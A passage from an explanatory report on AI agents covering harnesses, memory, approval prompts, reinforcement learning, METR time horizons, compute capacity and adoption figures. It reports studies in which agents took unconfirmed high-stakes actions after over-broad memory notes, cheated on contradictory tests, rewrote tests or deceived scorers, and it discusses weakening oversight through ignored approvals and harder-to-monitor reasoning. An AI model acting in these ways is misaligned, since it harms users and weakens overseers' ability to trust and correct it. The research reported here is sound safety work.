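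A harness can also let the model hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which is a new instance with its own context. Suppose the main agent needs to find which of 200 files defines a certain function. Searching might add 15,000 tokens to its context, and rereading them on each of the next 30 turns would add up to 450,000 tokens. If a sub-agent does the search and returns a 100-token answer, the main agent rereads only 3,000 tokens over those turns, although the sub-agent's own reading also uses tokens. Raschka points out that sub-agents need enough context to do the job, but also limits, such as read-only access to files. Otherwise they may duplicate one another's work or keep starting further sub-agents without end.

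### Memory between sessions

A new session normally starts without any context from the previous one. To carry information over, the harness can save the full transcript or give the model a tool for writing notes to a file, then load the saved text into the next session. This lets an agent remember, for example, that a user likes short answers, but an instruction meant for one task can also affect a different one.

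*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this causes harm. The researchers ran five Claude models and GPT-5.6 through harmless tasks, then started new sessions with either no memory, the raw transcript or the model's own notes. In one experiment, an agent did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The same model then faced 300 simulated situations with much higher stakes, in which it should have asked the user or checked something before acting. In one, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

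Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet acted unsafely 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of situation. The chores all involved code, but the notes had about as much effect in everyday situations. One of Sonnet's notes read, in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", though the user had said this about a single chore. A model that graded 599 such notes rated 93% of them broader than the original instruction.

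Notes also affected the models' judgement. After users had asked for kindness at a difficult time, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of cases, up from 21%. After users had complained about feedback that missed their mistakes, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In another experiment, agents first correctly updated outdated software tests and wrote notes about it. They then attempted programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised that of Claude Fable 5, the strongest model, only from 18% to 19%.

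Saving transcripts instead of notes would help, but not enough. Transcripts keep the original circumstances, yet they still raised the rate of unsafe actions by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to between 10% and 60%. Checking notes for overly broad wording isn't a reliable fix either, because a note's breadth did not consistently predict the agent's behavior. Liang and colleagues designed the situations to bring out harmful effects and loaded the memory into every session, relevant or not, so these rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for ordinary use. The results are still good evidence that memory can cause serious errors without an attacker or malicious user.

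### Asking for approval

A note in memory may stop a model from asking for permission, but a harness can require permission whatever the model writes. Fan and colleagues' harness, for example, sorts actions into those it allows, those it refuses and those that need approval. But people stop reading the approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions. They look more carefully at plans and reject 39% of them.

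Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, and replaced one of the approval requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. An automated check, in which a separate classifier examines each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests they were getting tired or careless.

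Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product. The testers also weren't protecting their own files, so people with more to lose might do better. Even so, the gap is large enough that routine approval by users looks like weak protection. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on its individual and team plans, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

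### From ReAct to today's coding agents

The loop dates back to at least October 2022, when Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning, acting and observing the result. *Learning to act*, a chapter of an online course, reports that with only one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of simulated household tasks than systems trained specifically to act.

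AutoGPT followed in spring 2023. It connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to web search and files, split a user's goal into smaller tasks and worked on them without asking for approval. It became popular very quickly, but most runs achieved little because the agent repeated itself or got stuck, and it ran up large bills. The chapter suggests that agents needed memory, feedback, planning and error recovery together before they could work well. The weakness of the models probably mattered at least as much. When researchers introduced the original SWE-bench, with 2,294 software problems, the best system they tested solved 1.96% of them.

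In 2024, Yang and colleagues released SWE-agent, which focused on giving models a better interface to the computer. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex that April. By then, better models were making simple harnesses much more useful. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a harness of only about 100 lines of code, solved 52.8% of problems with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenHands, a much more elaborate harness, solved 77.6% with Opus 4.5.

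### Changing only the scaffolding

Comparisons like this are hard to interpret because the same agent can get different results on the same tasks from one run to the next. Liu and Han therefore ran the same combinations of model and harness more than once. They tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. For four of the models, the table gives the number of tasks solved in each run, out of the 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified.

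| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No harness was best for every model. Changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. Because 45 tasks are too few to detect modest differences, Liu and Han also ran four of the models on most of the remaining tasks. On those, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

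Some combinations of model and harness did differ. Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode did not let the model continue after a reply reached its maximum length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

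The harness often had a bigger effect on cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement in results. One reason is that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions on every turn, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a harness with a short prompt can still use more tokens overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 turns in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the extra rereading made mini-SWE-agent use the most tokens of the three. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which compared three harnesses on 50 tasks, found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points.

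Other studies have found larger effects on success. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks involving several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.3% of the time in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. Some such gaps may come from how well researchers connected a harness to the test. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

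These results suggest that a capable model needs a working loop, suitable tools and enough room in its context, and that further improvements to the harness usually affect cost more than success on programming tasks. There is less evidence for other kinds of work. The effect of a harness may also depend on which one the model was trained with. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on one harness scored up to 29 points lower with another.

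## How does training make a model a better agent?

Since changes to the harness usually affect cost more than success, most of the recent improvement in agents has probably come from the models inside them. Better pre-training accounts for some of it, but developers also use reinforcement learning to train models directly on agent tasks. The model attempts a task with tools, a program scores the result, and an algorithm changes the weights to make successful sequences of steps more likely.

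### Learning from scored attempts

The shop's delivery bug could serve as a training task. The developer stores a copy of the faulty program, along with tests that pass only if a $50 order gets free delivery, and the harness starts the model on eight copies. The attempts differ because software picks tokens partly at random. One might search for "delivery", while another guesses at a file name or edits the wrong function. When an attempt ends, a program runs the tests and assigns a reward *r*, which is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

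A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task. It gives each attempt an advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. A success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and a failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens the model wrote in the two successes more probable and those in the six failures less probable, in proportion to these advantages. It ignores the tool results because the model didn't write them.

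A rare success changes the model more than a common one. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, but if seven succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.38. If all eight have the same result, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time, whereas one that solves it 25% of the time will get a mix of successes and failures about 90% of the time. Developers therefore need tasks the model can sometimes solve, and harder ones as it improves. This is also one reason to start from a model that has already learned a lot from text, since a model that never passes a test gets no reward.

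Nobody has to write out a correct solution, so the model can learn methods that no person demonstrated. But a single reward at the end of a long attempt gives very little information about which steps helped. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) computes advantages from the total reward for each attempt, as GRPO normally does. In the delivery example, a request for the nonexistent file `shipping.py` would get the same advantage, 1.73, as the edit that fixed the program. This partly averages out over many attempts, because useless requests also appear in failed ones, but it still makes learning from long tasks slow.

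Researchers are trying to assign credit more precisely. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) lists methods that combine credit for the whole attempt with credit for individual steps, and *SWE-MILE* (2026) assigns credit for milestones in long programming tasks. Pass-or-fail rewards are also the same for a methodical repair and a lucky one. To distinguish them, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, had the model compare pairs of its own attempts with the same test result. They turned its preferences into a small extra reward, which could never lift a failed attempt above a successful one. This improved the results of two Qwen models, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, on two sets of software problems.

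### Why software improved first

Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of scored attempts, and automated tests can score attempts at software tasks with little human work. Suppose one update of the weights uses eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the tests take two minutes per attempt. Enough computers working in parallel can score all 800 attempts in two minutes, whereas a person who needs half an hour to judge each one would take 400 hours. A software task can also restart from an identical copy, which is impossible with a real customer or a court case.

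Mathematics has similar advantages. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in both fields, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but developers have more trouble using it when nobody can define success precisely or when results take a long time. A new research direction, for example, might take a year to pay off, and even then it may be unclear whether another would have done better.

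Developers can ask people or other models to grade work that no program can check, but the agent then learns to do whatever the grader rewards, including what the grader rewards by mistake. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested models on two tasks that no program can check. The models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when they designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A model that scores arguments badly would also be a poor source of rewards for a model learning to write them.

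Commercial priorities probably contributed to software's lead. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that OpenAI has openly targeted cybersecurity and machine learning skills when training its Codex models. Models have also improved at other skills, though more slowly. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, a year after METR rated every model "clearly below the bar".

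Even in software, automated tests check only what someone thought to include. An agent that rewrites the test instead of fixing the bug may get full reward, and some agents have tried to deceive a scorer.

### How errors compound

Long tasks are hard partly because each step is another chance to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the agent never repairs one, then it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes it 90% of the time, though the two would be hard to tell apart over a few steps. The first has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task and the second a 693-step task, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long.

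Repairing errors can have the same effect as avoiding them. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unfixed error, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it fixes half of its errors, the rate is 61%. These figures leave out the extra steps that repairs take, and they apply only to errors the agent can undo. A coding agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but an agent that has paid the wrong supplier may not get the money back.

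An agent also has to notice an error before it can correct it. A failing test reveals a mistake in a program within minutes, but misreading a clause in a contract produces no error message. The quick checks that make software good for training also help an agent while it works.

Reinforcement learning can encourage a model to repair its mistakes, because an attempt that goes wrong but recovers and passes still gets the full reward. *Automating Formal Verification* trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a checker that can prove a program meets its specification. In one setup the model had a single attempt at each program, and in another it had up to four, with feedback from the checker. The model's repairs earned higher rewards as training went on, and the setup with feedback verified substantially more programs not seen in training. Some of that gain must come from having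 up to four tries instead of one.

### Measuring the time horizon

The usual measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes.

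To find these lengths, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a task that takes people about eight hours. They must speed up a tool for testing stock trades by writing custom code for graphics chips, without changing what the tool does.

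METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains what happens next. METR puts the model in a harness, runs it six times on each task, and has people review any successes that look like cheating. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With invented values of α = 4.2, β = 0.6 and *t* in minutes, that is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At *p* = 80% the left side is about 1.39, and the horizon is 26 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a similar gap, with 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

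If errors at each step were independent, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would be smaller. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would have an 80% chance of finishing 22 steps and a 50% chance of finishing 69, a ratio of about three. Recent models are even further from this prediction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in early 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. This is probably because tasks that take people the same amount of time differ in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again won't help with the tasks it always fails.

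### How fast the horizon is growing

The table shows estimates for five models. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
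| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the newest models. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper.

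More reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the acceleration, but the timing doesn't fit perfectly. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that scaling it up would produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 185 in 2024, but there was no large jump. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, argues that the faster trend will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest of that spending. The November figures don't yet show a return to the older, slower pace.

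We can be more confident about the rate of growth than about any particular horizon. In its January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times in the new suite are also mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the earlier analysis with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. According to Metavert, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

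A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

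### What the time horizon leaves out

A time horizon of a week refers to tasks that take people a week, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR's professionals come to each task with no background, like a new contractor, and someone who already knows the project might finish the same work much sooner. A week-long time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week. The tasks also can't be bundles of short ones, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

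Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR's original paper found that agents did much worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automated tests. METR also found that time horizons grew similarly in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

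A 50% chance of success is too low for many uses. A company that lets an agent pay invoices would want something closer to 99%, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. In the invented example above, where the 50% horizon is 128 minutes, the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds. That estimate isn't reliable, because it lies far from most of the data, but it shows that an agent with a long 50% horizon may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

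In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents worked on their own, they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time when checking training runs, but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

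Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% time horizons for real work at the two companies. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Some of this gap may come from errors in the extrapolation or from researchers assigning impossible tasks, but probably not all of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Time horizons seem to be a good guide to how fast agents are improving at well-specified technical work, but not to how much of someone's job they can do today.

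### Is agency safer when it comes from scaffolding?

In 2023 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt compared scaffolding with fine-tuning (further training of the weights for a particular purpose) as ways to make a language model more capable. Agents whose agency comes from scaffolding looked much safer to Cotton-Barratt, because their designers can make them highly transparent. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so a complicated plan has to pass through text. One call to the model might write the plan and others carry out its stages, and a person could read all the text passed between them. Fine-tuning seemed to Cotton-Barratt more useful for instilling virtues such as honesty.

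The argument assumes that most of an agent's agency comes from its scaffolding, but in current coding agents most of it comes from the model. In the experiments described earlier, changing the model altered more results than changing the harness did. The model decides which file to open, when to run a test and when to give up. Reinforcement learning has improved those decisions by changing the weights, which nobody can read as they would read a plan. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged this risk, citing Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation tend to beat structures people design by hand, but didn't think the risk would necessarily defeat the strategy.

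Transparency also requires the text to contain the reasoning that produced the action. Today's models write a great deal before they act, but a reward based only on test results doesn't directly encourage them to explain their reasoning. If a cryptic note leads to a correct program as often as a clear one does, both get the same advantage. Developers often have a second model review an agent's actions and written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

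Cotton-Barratt's comparison could still be correct for agents built differently. A lightly trained model inside a detailed workflow would probably be easier to inspect than a heavily trained model in a simple loop. The insurer's fixed workflow for claims is an extreme case. But such a system can't easily handle a problem its designer didn't foresee, and agents that relied mainly on scaffolding, such as AutoGPT, achieved little. Developers who want capable agents therefore have a strong incentive to train them heavily.

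Training also does not have to make an agent hard to understand. If the persona selection model remains accurate after a lot of reinforcement learning, people could partly predict an agent's behaviour from the character it has learned to play, even without reading each step. Trained agents would then be less dangerous than the argument suggests, but whether the persona selection model remains accurate is uncertain for the reasons given earlier.

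The harness carries out every tool call, so developers can record and block an agent's actions wherever its plan came from. If a record showed that an agent had deleted a customer's files, for example, developers could set the harness to block similar requests. But if the model didn't write down its reasons, developers may not be able to tell from the record alone whether it misunderstood the task or was pursuing something else.

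## How many agents can one model become, and how many are at work?

Training a leading model takes weeks or months, but the result is a file that is easy to copy. The weights of Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5, take up 500 gigabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can send them to another set of chips in 40 seconds. One set of weights can serve thousands of instances at once, so running more agents often doesn't require a second copy. The number of agents that can run at once therefore depends mainly on how many chips are available. It is harder to establish how many are running, because companies publish counts of users, products and downloads but rarely of agents.

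### Serving many instances from one copy

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. To produce a token, the chips must move the weights from memory to the circuits that do the calculations, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Doing this for a single instance would waste most of the work, so providers group instances into a batch. The chips then read the weights once and use them to calculate the next token for every instance in the batch.

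The instances in a batch share the weights, but each has its own context. For each instance, the rack stores the intermediate results from the text so far, the same results that providers keep for caching. With a context of 8,000 tokens, these take up about 280 megabytes per instance, so the weights take up as much memory as the contexts of roughly 1,800 instances.

Suppose each instance reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. By Epoch's estimate, moving the data for a batch of *B* instances takes about 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds, and the calculations take 1.5*B* milliseconds. The chips can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines how long the batch takes. A batch of 100 takes 919 milliseconds and a batch of 869 takes about 1,304, so serving nearly nine times as many instances takes only 42% longer. Above 869, the calculations take longer than moving the data, and adding instances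 gives each one its tokens more slowly without raising the rack's total output.

Long contexts reduce the number of instances a rack can serve. For every new token, the chips must read the instance's whole stored context, which grows to about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. The model also relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the work of processing a prompt grows faster than the prompt's length. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, a rack's total output stops rising at a batch of about 130. An agent adds to its context on every turn, so it becomes more expensive to serve as it works, unless the harness shortens the context.

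### What the newest chips could run

Epoch AI then estimated how much text the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. It counted 3.4 million chips in 48,000 racks at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and reduced its theoretical figures to fit 111 test runs on real hardware. Dividing the totals by 35 tokens per second, which Epoch treats as the slowest acceptable speed for a user, gives the number of streams, or replies the chips could write at the same time.

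| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous streams | Streams per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 12,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

The middle row is probably the best guide to coding agents, whose requests average about 25,000 tokens, although long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

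The true capacity for agents could easily be several times higher or lower than the table suggests. It could be lower because developers need many of their chips for training and experiments, and because Epoch guesses that leading models such as GPT-5.5 are considerably larger than Kimi K2.6, so each chip would serve fewer instances of them. It could be higher because the estimate leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing power and treats every request as new text, whereas agents mostly resend text that the provider has already cached.

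The capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, as companies install more and better chips. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens that Google and other providers process. Epoch put demand in May 2026 at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The low end assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as the average Meta employee, and the high end assumes that each used as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers. Neither company is typical, so the growth rates are probably more informative than the level. If both rates continue, the ratio of demand to capacity will nearly triple each year, and demand that starts at a tenth of capacity will overtake it in about two years.

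There are already signs of strain. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI had to find ways to serve subscribers more efficiently. It also cut its coding agent's context window from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, though it blamed billing problems for that change. Epoch expects shortages to raise the price of large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which are improving so quickly that these users may not notice much difference.

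### Converting tokens into workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power could match 7 million human workers, counting only tasks that OpenAI's models could already do. The 90% interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees.

The estimate starts with the number of tokens GPT-5 produced each day, which Epoch worked out in two ways. It first inferred from press reports that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could perform about 10²⁵ calculations a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. It then estimated that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages a day at about 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens, and added a quarter for other companies' use of the model. Combining the two methods gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

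Epoch then estimated how many tokens equal a day of human work, again using two methods. People think at about 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would match about 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day. That gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

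The upper end of the final interval is 750 times the lower end, and other methods would widen it further. Dividing the same computing power by an estimate of the brain's computing power gives only about 100,000 workers. I put more weight on the conversion based on METR's tasks because it compares finished work, but it covers only software. The estimate is also for GPT-5, and both models and computing capacity have grown a lot since then.

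Even with a precise figure, we would not know how many jobs AI could replace, because most jobs include some tasks that agents can't do, however many agents are available. Where the agents work could still matter. Epoch notes that the leading AI companies employed only about 10,000 people in total, so a small fraction of 7 million extra workers would greatly expand the AI research workforce if they could do most of the research.

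Human-equivalent workers, agents and streams are also different units. An agent uses a stream only while the model is processing text. Thirteen agents could take turns on one stream if each writes for ten seconds and then waits two minutes for a test to run. But one agent that hands work to five sub-agents may need five streams at once.

A stream running continuously at 35 tokens per second produces about 3 million tokens a day. That is equivalent to about 13 workers if measured by thinking speed, but only 0.4 to 4 if measured by METR's tasks. The 14 million streams in the table's last row could therefore represent from 5 million to 180 million workers, and this range doesn't account for differences between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.

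### How many people use agents

No one has a full count of running agents, and even the companies that serve the models can't easily make one. Anthropic explains in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same agent, so a thousand requests could come from one agent or from a thousand.

User counts are easier to find, especially for OpenAI's Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported over 5 million at the start of June. The Chinese news article *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the head of Codex announced 20 million in August.

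Some of that growth may come from a change in July, when OpenAI began counting Codex users together with those of ChatGPT Work, a similar agent for research and office tasks. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not explain what makes a user "active", or over what period. OpenAI also reset everyone's usage limits at several milestones, which encouraged people to use the agents more. But internal figures obtained by CNBC also showed about 20 million weekly users for OpenAI's coding and work agents together, so the total is probably about right.

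Agents are still much less common than chatbots. According to 鲍 in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, about 45 times as many as use OpenAI's agents.

There is better evidence about the growth of Anthropic's Claude Code than about its total number of users. Its user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, but outside tracking cited by 虎嗅网 suggests growth had slowed to 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8% for Codex. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had more than 20 million users by mid-2025, according to the software vendor Panto. That figure is hard to compare with the others because Copilot can also suggest single lines of code without acting as an agent.

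One user can run several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users had at least three agents running at once at some point each week. But most agents are idle most of the time. If each of OpenAI's 20 million users had one agent running for 5 hours a week, about 600,000 would be running at an average moment. At 20 hours a week, it would be about 2.4 million. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, though the agent is waiting for the user during some of that time. My best guess is that OpenAI's 20 million users kept between several hundred thousand and a few million agents running at once.

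User counts also leave out agents that no user starts. Staufer and colleagues list 13 platforms that companies use to build agents for their own business. On several of them, an agent can start whenever an email arrives or a database changes. If one employee sets up such an agent, the company might have thousands of instances of it running every day.

### Consumer agents and OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold that turns a language model into a general-purpose personal agent. Reid and colleagues say that OpenClaw and a similar system, Hermes, are designed to pursue open-ended requests with a lot of freedom. An employee who wants to use such an agent at work may need approval from the company's security or legal staff, but someone at home can install it whether or not they have thought about the risks. OpenClaw became widely known in early 2026, together with Moltbook, a social network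 for agents.

We know much less about how many people use OpenClaw than about Codex. OpenClaw is open source, so people can run it without registering, and download counts don't distinguish someone who runs several copies from someone who quits after a day. Companies can't easily count the agents that visit their services either, since 21 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six of them identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Reid and colleagues nevertheless found that consumer agents were starting to appear as customers of services built for people.

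### Products, surveys and forecasts

The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 products available at the end of that year, 24 of which were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. It includes only general-purpose agents that are either widely searched for or made by a prominent company. Another list that it cites has more than 600 entries. The number of products in the index overstates their variety, because almost all of them, apart from those of Chinese developers, run on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

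Surveys suggest wide interest in agents but don't measure how many are in use. In mid-2025, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed people at 1,993 companies, and 62% said their organisation was at least experimenting with agents. A firm where three employees had tried an agent would count the same as a firm that had handed over its customer service to agents.

McKinsey has also forecast that agents could automate work worth $2.9 trillion in the United States by 2030. It based the forecast on estimates of which tasks machines could do, not on measurements of what agents do now. Staufer and colleagues warn that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

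Vendors' figures on current use are better evidence than forecasts, but they also require caution. In a June 2026 study, OpenAI reported that 98% of its employees used Codex. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every number in the study came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also reported that its median researcher generated 56 times as many output tokens with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Other firms will probably change more slowly, since these employees work for the company that makes the tool. More tokens also don't mean proportionally more work gets done, because an agent can use a great many on a failed attempt.

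### What agents are used for

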